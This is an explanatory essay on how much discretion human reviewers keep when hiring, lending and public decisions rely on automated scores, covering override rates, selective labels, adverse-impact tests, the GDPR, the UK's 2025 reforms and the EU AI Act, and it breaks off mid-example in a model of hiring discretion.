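# Human discretion and oversight when employers, lenders and public agencies decide with automated scores

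## How a score becomes a decision

An automated score is a number, rank, tier or recommendation that software assigns to a person to predict an outcome or rate the person's suitability for something. Employers use scores to choose whom to interview, lenders to choose whom to lend to, and landlords to choose tenants. Judges see scores when they decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Public agencies use them to choose which welfare claims to investigate and which reports of child abuse to follow up. In most of these settings, someone at the organisation can still override the score, at least on paper. Discretion is that power, both as the rules grant it and as it exists in practice. A recruiter may have full authority to rescue a low-scoring applicant, but she has very little discretion in practice if she never opens the file.

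### From data to cut-off

The data used for scoring differs by field. *Key findings*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists what employers score: CVs and written applications, play in behaviour games, psychometric tests, and interview transcripts. Most of this scoring happens before an applicant has dealt with a person. Lenders start from the credit file. FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, rank consumers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the next 24 months. Classic FICO scores run from 300 to 850.

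FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) describes how modellers build a credit score. It is a chapter of the examiners' manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank supervisor. The text dates from March 2007 and its brand names are outdated, but the steps are still the usual ones. A modeller takes a sample of past accounts, normally at least 1,000 good ones, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, and looks for characteristics that separate good from bad. Each answer earns points, which add up to the score. Each bank chooses its own definition of "bad", which for mainstream borrowers usually includes payments 90 days late or more. Someone independent of the design then tests the model on accounts that the modeller held back. Even a model that passes this test mostly just ranks people. Turning a rank into a probability ("one in twenty of these will go bad") requires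 calibration, which each bank has to do on its own customers.

To turn a score into a decision, an organisation needs a cut-off, the score at which the recommended treatment changes, for example from "reject" to "advance". A lender chooses its cut-off by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the losses they bring, and a bank that wants to grow can lower its cut-off and accept more defaults. Two banks can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same person with the same score without either having misread the data.

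Hiring involves more steps. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) divides it into retrieving a pool of candidates, filtering the pool by fixed requirements, ranking those who remain, judging individual cases and acting on the judgement. Mistakes at an early step limit every later one. If the filter treats a missing entry for "right to work" as a "no", even the most careful reviewer at the end will never see that candidate.

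### How much room each design leaves

Staff have the least discretion where software rejects everyone below the cut-off. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that software may reject them before a recruiter can look at their application. Card issuers also let software decide every application whose score falls in an "auto-decline" or "auto-approve" range. Some lenders have staff review only the applicants whose scores fall in a band around the cut-off. Others use two scores, and the difficult cases are the applicants who pass one and fail the other.

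With a ranked list, the recruiter can read as far down as she likes, though how far she gets depends mostly on how much time she has. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example of a thorough review, in which a recruiter looks at every candidate's score, profile and answers, and has access to their CVs, before deciding. The regulator counts that as a human decision. If a recruiter using the same software reads from the top only until she has enough people to interview, the result is close to automatic rejection for everyone further down.

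Colour tiers produce a similar split. In another of the ICO's cases, a manager can see each candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green rating, and has had training to review all of them. In practice the manager reads the greens and some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. For the reds, the ICO concludes, this is a solely automated decision, which in UK data protection law means one without meaningful human involvement, even though a person clicked the button. So one process can contain human decisions about some applicants and automated decisions about others. (The ICO suspects that this is common: in the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on over 30 employers, it found that many were probably making solely automated decisions.)

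In other cases, the software makes a recommendation and a person has to decide. Some judges in Wisconsin receive a recommendation, computed from a risk score, on whether to release a defendant on a signature or require cash bail. They often depart from it, mostly towards leniency, according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). A score can also be one of several items in a file, with no recommendation attached, as when a loan officer reads it alongside a statement of income and debts. This leaves the most room for discretion, though a single number at the top of a thick file may well influence the decision more than anybody intended.

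The last two designs depend on the person checking the score. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is hard to detect from outside. A manager who agrees with every score may have checked each case and found nothing wrong, may have checked nothing, or may have had too little time to check properly, such as half an hour for fifty files.

### A post with 2,400 applicants

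An invented example shows how limited reading time can determine which applications a recruiter considers. A post draws 2,400 applications. That is about the average per position at pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play online games and whose data *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed. At two minutes each, reading all the applications would take 80 hours, or two working weeks. The employer buys a scoring tool and sets the cut-off to remove the lowest 40%, or 960 people. The remaining 1,440 applications would still take 48 hours to read. The recruiter has only an afternoon, so she sorts the list by score and reads the top 100, which takes three hours and twenty minutes.

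A person has now read 100 of the 2,400 applications, or 4.2%. Of the 2,300 rejected unread, 960 (42%) fell below the employer's official cut-off. The other 1,340 passed it but ranked below the hundredth applicant, whose score became a second cut-off that nobody chose.

Suppose the recruiter advances 70 of the 100 applicants and turns down 30. An override is a decision that departs from the score's recommendation, so how often she overrode the tool depends on which cut-off counts as the recommendation. Bank supervisors have long distinguished two kinds of override. FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), a companion chapter of the same manual, defines a high-side override as refusing someone above the cut-off and a low-side override as approving someone below it. The high-side rate is the number of refusals above the cut-off divided by everyone above it, and the low-side rate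 is the number of approvals below the cut-off divided by everyone below it. The overall rate is all overrides divided by all applicants.

| Where "advance" ends | "Advance" overridden | "Reject" overridden | Overall override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the 100th applicant, where she stopped | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0 of 2,300 (0%) | 30 of 2,400 (1.25%) |
| At the employer's cut-off | 1,370 of 1,440 (95%) | 0 of 960 (0%) | 1,370 of 2,400 (57%) |

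The top row is probably the fairer description, since the recruiter treated the top 100 as the tool's suggestions. She rejected almost a third of its favourable recommendations and reversed none of its unfavourable ones, although the overall override rate of 1.25% makes it look as if she nearly always followed the software. Her discretion was one more hurdle for applicants near the top and made no difference to the other 2,300. The bottom row gives a rate of 57% for the same afternoon's work, mainly because it counts 1,340 people she never got to as overrides. An override rate is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator and the direction of the overrides.

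The reasons for overrides matter as well as how often they happen. The FDIC sorts overrides into three types: informational, where staff learn something the score left out; policy, where management has a special rule for some kind of application; and intuitional, which rest on judgement alone. It wants banks to use all three sparingly if the score works, because it considers a high volume of overrides equivalent to having no cut-off. But it also tells examiners to look harder at a bank that reports no exceptions to its lending policy, because the policy may be too vague for anything to count as an exception.

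### Discretion before anyone applies

By the time the recruiter opens the list, other people have already used their discretion. If the employer in the example had set the cut-off to remove 30% of applicants instead of 40%, the recommendation would have changed for 240 people, and reading 240 applications takes a full working day. Whoever sets the recruiter's hours decides how many applications get read. Someone also chose what the software should look for. A client of pymetrics does this mainly by picking at least 50 current employees in the role as examples of success, which the company's model then learns to tell apart from random profiles in its database. With other tools, recruiters set weights for traits such as adaptability.

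The ICO does not accept these earlier choices as meaningful human involvement, because people make them long before there is a particular applicant whose outcome they could change. This seems right as a reading of a law about individual decisions. Oddly, though, it means that the choices affecting the most people do not count when a regulator asks whether a human made the decision.

### Why it is hard to tell whether an override was right

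Overrides are easier to count than to judge. Suppose a lender's score predicts 30 defaults among the 100 applicants just below the cut-off. A loan officer reviews their files and approves ten of the applicants anyway, and one of the ten defaults. That 10% default rate is well below the predicted 30%, so she appears to have improved on the score.

Now consider the 90 whom the bank turned away. Perhaps 29 of them would have defaulted. Then the score was right about the group and the officer has an eye for exceptions. Or perhaps only 9 would have. Then the score was too harsh on everybody, and she could have drawn ten names from a hat and expected the same result. One of these stories argues for giving her more files and the other for lowering the cut-off, and the bank's records are identical under both, because nobody defaults on a loan they never got. (There is also plain luck. If the true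 rate is 30%, ten names from the hat will include at most one defaulter about 15% of the time.)

Outcomes are visible only for people who were hired, lent to or released, which is known as the problem of selective labels. The problem is worse when staff override a score to refuse someone rather than accept them. When the officer refuses ten people above the cut-off, none of them produces an outcome, so no record can show that she was wrong. In bail decisions, a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a new crime outside, so later events can embarrass a judge for overriding the score only if the judge released the defendant. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the same gap in child protection, where an agency learns what happened only in the hotline reports that its staff chose to take up.

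The scores have the same gap because modellers build them from the same records. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a bank wants to know how likely an applicant is to repay, but a model trained only on past borrowers estimates how likely an applicant is to repay given that a loan officer already judged them likely to. Lenders try to correct for this with "reject inference", which means guessing how rejected applicants would have done and adding the guesses to the sample. The FDIC's chapter says they guess because lending to people the bank would otherwise refuse, just to improve the model, costs too much.

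Researchers have a better method when cases are randomly assigned to decision-makers, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reviews several versions of it. If two judges see similar defendants, and one releases 60 in 100 while the other releases 80, the lenient judge's extra releases give some idea of what would have happened if the strict judge had released more people. But the method provides no information about defendants whom every judge detains. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses another problem, which is that a judge often sees things that never reach the data, such as how a defendant behaves in court. Two people who look the same in the records may therefore not have looked the same to her. This extra information is the usual reason for involving a person in the decision, but it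 also makes her decisions hard to check.

### Groups, vendors and deployers

Differences between groups are easier to measure, because the selection result is known for every applicant. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 300 of 500 white applicants (60%) and 45 of 100 Black applicants (45%) pass the cut-off, the impact ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from US federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group.

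A low ratio can be an accident of small numbers, so Bommasani and colleagues also require statistical significance, with the standard test for two proportions:

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two groups' selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants, and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate for both groups combined. A $z$ of 1.96 or more counts as significant, and in the example it is 2.8. If 30 of 50 applicants in one group and 9 of 20 in the other were selected, the ratio would still be 0.75, but $z$ would fall to 1.1 and the difference would no longer be significant.

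Passing the test has never guaranteed that a tool is lawful. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, warned employers of this in guidance that Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI* summarises. The test's official standing is now in doubt. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent a final rule for White House review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines, probably including those on identifying adverse impact. The statute behind the guidelines stays in place. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) adds that private plaintiffs and state regulators can still bring claims over unequal effects, and the calculation is useful regardless of who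 requires it.

The ratio depends on whose selections it counts. The vendor, which builds or supplies the scoring tool, can test the tool's recommendations. The deployer (the employer, lender, landlord or agency that uses the tool to decide about people) also knows what its staff did afterwards. In the invented post, the vendor might find equal pass rates at the cut-off without knowing that the recruiter stopped at the hundredth name, where the groups' selection rates could be quite different. Deployers may also lack information about the tool. Vendors sometimes refuse to show a bank their formulas and assumptions and offer an outside party's validation report instead, but the FDIC still holds the bank's management responsible. One vendor may also serve many deployers (156 employers in the pymetrics data), and none of them can see from its own records what happens to the same applicant at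 the others.

### Three positions

One view is that a person should make the final decision, with enough time and authority to depart from the score, because people can notice and weigh facts about an individual that software misses. The main opposing view is that scores predict better than people do on average, so organisations should follow them and rarely override them. A third view places less weight on who makes each decision and more on overseeing the institutions that choose tools and cut-offs, and the vendors that supply many of those institutions, because someone who reviews cases one at a time cannot see patterns across thousands of them.

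## The case for letting a person make the final decision

People who want a human to make the final decision usually give one of two reasons. Some expect better decisions, because a person can find out facts the software didn't have. Others think an applicant deserves a hearing from someone with the power to decide in her favour, whether or not hearings make decisions more accurate. The two arguments support different rules about when a person must step in, and the laws in this field reflect both.

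### The argument from accuracy

A score reflects only the data behind it, and the person deciding may know relevant facts that the data leave out. A loan officer may know that an applicant's main client has just signed a three-year contract. A recruiter may know that a candidate left her last job after five months because the office closed.

The data can also be wrong. If a credit file mixes up two people with the same name, the software will score one of them on the other's debts, and the score won't show the mistake. A person reviewing the file can notice that a 24-year-old seems to have taken out a mortgage in 1998. Other circumstances are too rare for a model to have learned much about. If an applicant has a two-year gap in her CV because she donated a kidney to her brother and had to recover from complications, a model will probably treat it like any other gap.

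An invented example shows what this knowledge could be worth. A lender earns £1,000 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses £4,000 on each default. If $q$ is the probability of default, a loan earns on average

$$1000(1-q) - 4000q,$$

which is positive when $q$ is below 20%. The lender therefore sets its cut-off at a 20% risk. Now take 100 applicants whose scores put them at 25%. The lender refuses them all and earns nothing.

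The score may be accurate for the group as a whole but miss differences within it. Suppose that for 25 of the applicants, the negative entry on file comes from a bank's error or a hospital stay, and their real risk is 10%. The other 75 have a risk of 30%, so the average is still 25%. An officer who identifies the 25 and approves them earns the lender £500 on each, or £12,500 in total.

Extra information never makes an ideal decision-maker's choices worse, because she can ignore it, and it improves them only when it moves somebody across the cut-off. Real officers may not use it so well. If the officer in this example also believes the hard-luck stories of 25 applicants from the riskier group, each of those loans loses £500 on average, which wipes out the whole gain even before counting the cost of her time. The argument from accuracy therefore requires people to know things the model doesn't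 and to be good at telling which of those things matter.

### The argument from fair treatment

When a lender refuses an applicant because she has a 25% risk of default, it does so even though three out of four people in her risk group repay. She may accept the calculation and still object that nobody at the bank considered her as an individual.

Defenders of human decisions can accept the common argument that loan officers generalise too, from fewer cases and with less care than automated scores. They want the decision made by someone who would listen if the applicant had something to say, and whose mind the applicant could change. A loan officer may have hunches about freelancers, for example, but a freelancer can dispute them with her.

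A person can explain why a factor should count against someone in the applicant's position, and can disregard it if the applicant shows that it shouldn't. A manager or a court can later ask her to defend her decision. Software can list the factors that lowered a score, often more exactly than a person can describe her own thinking, but it can't justify counting a factor or drop it when the applicant objects with good reason. The literature on automated decisions uses the term "contestability" to mean that the person affected can challenge a decision before someone who has the power to change it.

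A preference for human autonomy can justify letting a person make the final decision even if overrides are not more accurate. The EU's AI Act warns about people who trust software too much but not about those who trust it too little. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human autonomy even if it meant occasional human error. They add that such errors can harm other people, since a reviewer who wrongly rejects the software's output can violate the rights of the person the decision is about.

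That last point limits the argument more than its supporters tend to admit. Fair treatment may justify a rejected applicant's demand that a person decide, but it doesn't justify a recruiter turning down someone the score would have advanced, because applicants gain nothing from another chance to be rejected. The laws described below nevertheless treat both kinds of override the same way.

The two arguments also imply different timing for the review. If the aim is accuracy, a person should look before the decision takes effect, at least wherever the reviewer might know something useful. A later review may be enough to give applicants a hearing, provided they know they can ask for it.

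### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to have software alone make decisions about them that have legal or similarly significant effects. Lawyers generally read this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects.

Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making*, a compliance glossary, summarises the three exceptions in the second paragraph: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. For decisions under the contract and consent exceptions, the third paragraph requires safeguards that at least let the person give her point of view, contest the result and get a human to intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must supply its own safeguards. The fourth paragraph mostly forbids automated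 decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision before it is made. When software decides alone under one of the article's exceptions, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene afterwards.

The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing but does not define the word. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that nobody is sure how much human involvement is enough for a decision to fall outside the restriction, and that an outsider can hardly ever prove whether a human made a particular decision. In its *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's highest court narrowed one way of avoiding the restriction by treating a credit score as itself the automated decision when the lender's answer depends decisively on it.

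Regulators seem to be taking the article more seriously. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects it to an €825 million fine for Uber, though this is a trade journalist's account and the regulator's own decision would be better evidence. In November 2026 the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, chose recruitment using AI as the topic of its 2027 joint enforcement action, according to *Actualité du CEPD*, a notice from the French regulator CNIL.

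### The UK turns the rule around

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote its rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Four new articles replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, and they don't apply to earlier decisions.

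Article 22A writes the test of meaningful human involvement into the statute and defines significant decisions in much the same terms as EU law. Article 22B keeps two restrictions. An organisation that uses sensitive data needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and in the second case the decision must also be necessary for a contract or be required or authorised by law. Organisations also can't rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a list of pre-approved public purposes that spares them the usual weighing of their interests against people's rights. Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about every significant automated decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention and let them contest the outcome. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

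In the EU, an employer that wants software to reject applicants with no human review must fit one of the three exceptions. Consent is a doubtful one when an applicant who refuses might lose the job. In the UK, the employer can rely on the ordinary ground of legitimate interests, as long as it uses no sensitive data and provides the safeguards. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, the ICO calls the new UK arrangement "a right of challenge with safeguards".

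Human review on request addresses most of the concern about fair treatment but much less of the concern about accuracy, because a person learns about the closed office or the mixed-up credit file only if the applicant complains. In the invented post, the employer rejected 2,300 people unread. If one in fifty of them asked for a human, the recruiter would have 46 more files to read, which would take only about an hour and a half at two minutes each. The other 2,254 applications would still be unread.

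California rules that take effect on 1 January 2027 require businesses to let people opt out of automated tools for significant decisions about work, housing and credit. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the result, according to National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology*.

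### What the ICO counts as meaningful

In March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on the new UK rules. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the most relevant chapter here, begins by explaining what counts as a decision in automated decision-making (ADM). A lettings platform makes a decision when its software analyses someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then refuses the lease, because this involves a judgement about the person. Software that accepts only certain payment cards in a shop just applies a rule the shop set in advance, so it does not count as making a decision.

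The ICO says that for human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should examine the decision while the outcome can still change, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also consider the data behind the decision and be trained to understand the system's logic, limits and risks.

The reviewer has to meet these criteria for every person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the cases that nobody checks are still decided automatically. She must also review each case before the organisation applies the decision, while she can still change the recommendation. Someone who only enters the data doesn't count as a reviewer. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the reviewer took part.

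Two of the ICO's examples show how it distinguishes human decisions from automated ones. In the first, which it considers a human decision, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. In the second, a bank's software decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and staff look at the case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO considers this decision automated because the review happens after it has been made.

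The first example assumes that the manager really reviewed the data, which is the hardest thing to establish. The criteria include no minimum time per case and no expected override rate. This is probably sensible, since a careful reviewer should have few reasons to disagree with a good score, but employers have to guess how much review is enough.

They are also still working from draft guidance on AI and automated decisions. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026. Its page of guidance in development, *Technology*, now lists the final version for "Winter 2026", after earlier target dates in spring and summer. On 13 November, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice will follow, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) forecasts that it will take effect no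 earlier than 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which gives it more weight than ordinary guidance.

### Articles 14 and 26(2) of the AI Act

The GDPR addresses whether a person took part in a decision, while the EU's AI Act specifies in more detail what that person must be able to do. These requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits.

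Article 14 is addressed to vendors, which the Act calls providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under its fourth paragraph, the people in charge of oversight must be in a position, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
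- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An employer could therefore break the law by assigning oversight to a temporary worker who isn't allowed to override the system, even if the vendor supplied a working override button.

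The Act also has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, and vendors judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier worry about tools that vendors say merely support a human assessment, because automation bias can lead people to defer to the tool's output, so that the tool in effect makes the decision. However, the exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so most tools that score applicants probably don't qualify.

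None of these duties binds anyone yet. They were due to apply to hiring and credit tools from 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law has postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, is 2 August 2028.

### Can a regulator enforce awareness?

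Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. They also find the duty on automation bias awkwardly placed, because it falls on the vendor, who controls the screen and the instructions. Tiredness, workload, training and the fear of blame also affect how readily people defer to a machine. The deployer largely controls those, but the article on deployers' duties never mentions automation bias.

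Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a vendor doesn't fulfill its duty under Article 14 by putting a warning in the manual if the warning changes nothing, because the article requires oversight to be effective. They add that deployers share this duty to the extent that they control the causes of ineffective oversight.

Even on that stricter reading, a breach is hard to prove because awareness is a state of mind. Courts do establish states of mind, such as intent in criminal cases, and here they might infer a lack of awareness from the reviewer's bias. But one mistaken agreement with the software is weak evidence of bias. Psychologists usually detect automation bias through experiments over many decisions, and re-creating an employer's process as an experiment would cost too much for most legal disputes.

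There is often no agreed right answer to compare a decision with, either. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a vendor promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.75. The reviewer sees this, judges the process fair and lets the result stand. She may have deferred to the machine, but she may also have had good reason, because with so few candidates the significance test described earlier gives a $z$ of about 0.5, far from significant. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on any fixed ratio, so the vendor's figure wouldn't settle the question in court.

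Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony about working conditions is the most practical kind of proof for now. An expert could look at what the employer told its reviewers about automation bias, or at the time stamps on their decisions. This seems promising because if the records show 36 seconds per file, nobody has to establish what the reviewer was thinking. Taken literally, a duty to be aware of automation bias is close to unenforceable, but a regulator can investigate whether an employer met a duty to provide conditions in which a person could plausibly check the score.

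### The nominal reviewer

One objection to all these rules is that a deployer can comply on paper with very little effort. It can train a reviewer and give her written authority to override the score, then assign her so many files that she agrees with everything. The GDPR and its UK version create an incentive to do this, because applicants have the special rights to human intervention and to contest the outcome only when the decision is solely automated. An employer that can pass off a click as human involvement avoids those obligations, and the applicant would be worse off than with no reviewer. The ICO's findings about employers suggest that the risk is real.

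Defenders reply that a nominal reviewer doesn't satisfy the law, even with good paperwork. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports the ICO's view that if reviewers routinely agree with the software and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The ICO also wanted reviewers to feel confident that they could override the software without being penalised. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* (2026) reports that the ICO still holds that some human involvement isn't necessarily enough to avoid the rules on solely automated decisions.

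Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, applied similar reasoning to a company that planned to score and rank CVs with AI. The company described the tool as support and promised that a human would make every final decision. Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* reports that the AEPD still issued a formal warning, a preventive measure rather than a penalty. The AEPD said that the decision-maker must be able to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a deployer could comply with both of the AI Act's articles on oversight and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR, because the *SCHUFA* test depends on what actually determined the outcome.

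This reply is convincing about what the law means but less so about what happens in offices. Its most useful point is that the ICO's 2019 position makes the deployer show that the reviewer thought about the decision, so missing records count against the deployer. Regulators would nearly always fail if they had to prove that she hadn't. But somebody has to ask for the records first, and a rejected applicant who hears that a recruiter made the decision has little reason to suspect otherwise.

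Genuine review also takes many hours of reading, which the employer bought the tool to avoid. An employer unwilling to pay for those hours could instead tell applicants that software decides and offer human review to anyone who objects. UK law now allows this in most cases. In the EU, the employer would first need to qualify for one of the three exceptions. An employer that doesn't qualify has a stronger motive to keep a reviewer who approves the software's decisions without examining them.

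## The case for following the score

A reviewer who always agrees with the software fails the legal tests of meaningful involvement. But if the score predicts better than she does, her decisions will be more accurate than those of a conscientious colleague who reads every file and often disagrees with the score. People who want to narrow discretion think scores usually do predict better than reviewers, and they can cite about seventy years of research.

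### Clinical and statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate in 1954 with a short book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. It compared two ways of combining facts already collected. In the clinical method, a person thinks over the file and forms a judgement. In the statistical or "mechanical" method, a formula turns the facts into a prediction, in the same way each time. An interviewer's rating can be one of the numbers in the formula, so the case for following the score is compatible with holding interviews.

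*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) counted the results of 136 comparisons between formulas and human judgment. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two did about equally well in another 64, and people were clearly better in 8. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a formal meta-analysis, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

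So people often did as well as the formula. But when the two do equally well, the formula is the better choice if it costs less to run, and clear wins for people were rare. Grove and Meehl thought that chance explained some of the eight wins, and that in others the people had more information than the formula. This fits the argument that a reviewer helps when she knows something the software doesn't. However, Grove and colleagues found that people did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, where one would expect a person to have the advantage.

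These studies tested formulas against known outcomes in health and human behaviour. They give no support to a vendor's tool that nobody has tested.

More recent research on reoffending shows that whether algorithms beat people depends on how the comparison is set up. COMPAS, a commercial risk score, uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, but according to *Psychological AI* it predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment behind that comparison and got nearly the same result. But algorithms beat people in the three other datasets they tried. The gap was especially large when participants weren't told immediately whether each prediction was right, and algorithms also did better when both they and the participants had richer information. Recruiters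 and judges seldom get immediate feedback and usually have detailed files, so their work looks more like the conditions in which people did worse than algorithms.

### Why simple rules do well

Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, explained in the 1970s why even crude formulas can beat experts. People are good at choosing which facts matter and at knowing whether each one raises or lowers the odds of an outcome, such as that missed payments make default more likely. They are much worse at combining the facts, because they weigh a fact heavily in one file and overlook it in the next.

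A formula adds them up consistently, and its exact weights matter surprisingly little. Suppose the best formula gives missed payments twice the weight of existing debts, and a lazy modeller gives them equal weight. If the two items are on the same scale and unrelated to each other, the correlation between the two scores is

$$\frac{2\times 1 + 1\times 1}{\sqrt{2^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+1^2}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.95,$$

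where 1 would mean that both formulas rank every applicant identically. If people with many missed payments also tend to have large debts, the correlation is higher still.

*Psychological AI* describes a modern method for predicting whether defendants will appear in court. The method selects a few factors, fits their weights by regression and then rounds them. A clerk could work out this kind of score on a card, so following a score need not mean following a secret one.

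Dawes also found that a formula fitted to an expert's past judgements often predicts better than the expert, because it applies her sense of what matters consistently.

### Noise

Researchers use the term "noise" for unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. If two loan officers read the same file and one approves it while the other refuses, at least one of them is wrong. The same officer may also decide differently when she rereads the file a month later, perhaps because she has just read an unusually strong application.

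These errors don't cancel out. If an officer approves one borrower who defaults and refuses one who would have repaid, her approval rate looks right. But using the earlier figures for the invented lender, the two mistakes cost the bank £5,000, with £4,000 lost on the default and £1,000 in missed profit.

Noise also limits how well even a wise judge can predict. Suppose an interviewer rates the same candidates twice and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.5, so half the variance in her ratings is random. If the average of many such ratings would correlate at 0.40 with later performance, a single rating would correlate at only $0.40 \times \sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.28. The employer could recover much of the difference by averaging the ratings of several interviewers, but it would have to pay for their time.

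Differences between reviewers also weaken the argument that human discretion is fairer. An applicant may want a person to decide, but she can reasonably complain if the answer depends on who happened to open her file.

Consistency is no guarantee of accuracy, of course. Software that wrongly marks down everyone with a career gap has no noise at all.

### When a manager knows more but wants something else

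So far this section has treated the reviewer as little more than an unreliable calculator. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) models a manager who knows things the score leaves out but whose preferences also differ from her employer's. Her overrides reflect both her knowledge and her preferences, and the employer can't tell from any single override which was responsible.

In the model, a test marks each applicant green or yellow. Greens have higher average quality ($\mu_G$) than yellows ($\mu_Y$), but quality, $a$, varies within each colour. The employer hires a fixed share of applicants, small enough for greens to fill every job. The manager's interview gives her a private signal of quality, $a$ plus a random error. She also notices something else, $b$, that has nothing to do with quality. It might be a shared hobby, or a confident manner that she mistakes for competence.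 Her payoff from hiring someone is

$$U = (1-k)\,a + k\,b,$$

and she hires the applicants for whom she expects $U$ to be highest. The weight $k$ measures her bias. At 0 she wants exactly what the employer wants, and at 1 she ignores quality altogether. Honest mistakes and favouritism both count as bias here, because they do the same damage.

An employer that allows no discretion hires greens at random and gets average quality $\mu_G$. It should therefore allow discretion only if the average quality of the people the manager would hire is higher:

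$$E[a \mid \text{Hire}] > \mu_G.$$

Writing out the left side and rearranging gives

$$\frac{(1-k)\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{(1-k)^2\sigma^2 + k^2\sigma_b^2}}\; M \;>\; y\,(\mu_G-\mu_Y).$$

The right side is the loss in quality from hiring yellows, which is their share of hires, $y$, times the average gap in quality. The left side is the gain from private information, which lets the manager pick better people within each colour. The term $\sigma^2$ is the variation in quality that her interviews reveal, and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of $b$. $M$ reflects how selective she is and is between 1.3 and 1.4 in the example below. As $k$ rises, the gain shrinks because she bases more of her choices on $b$.

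Suppose quality is the number of months a worker stays in the job. Green applicants would stay 10 months on average and yellow applicants 8. Half the applicants are green, and the employer hires one applicant in five. Quality within a colour, the interview error and $b$ each have a standard deviation of 4 months. Two managers interview equally well but differ in bias.

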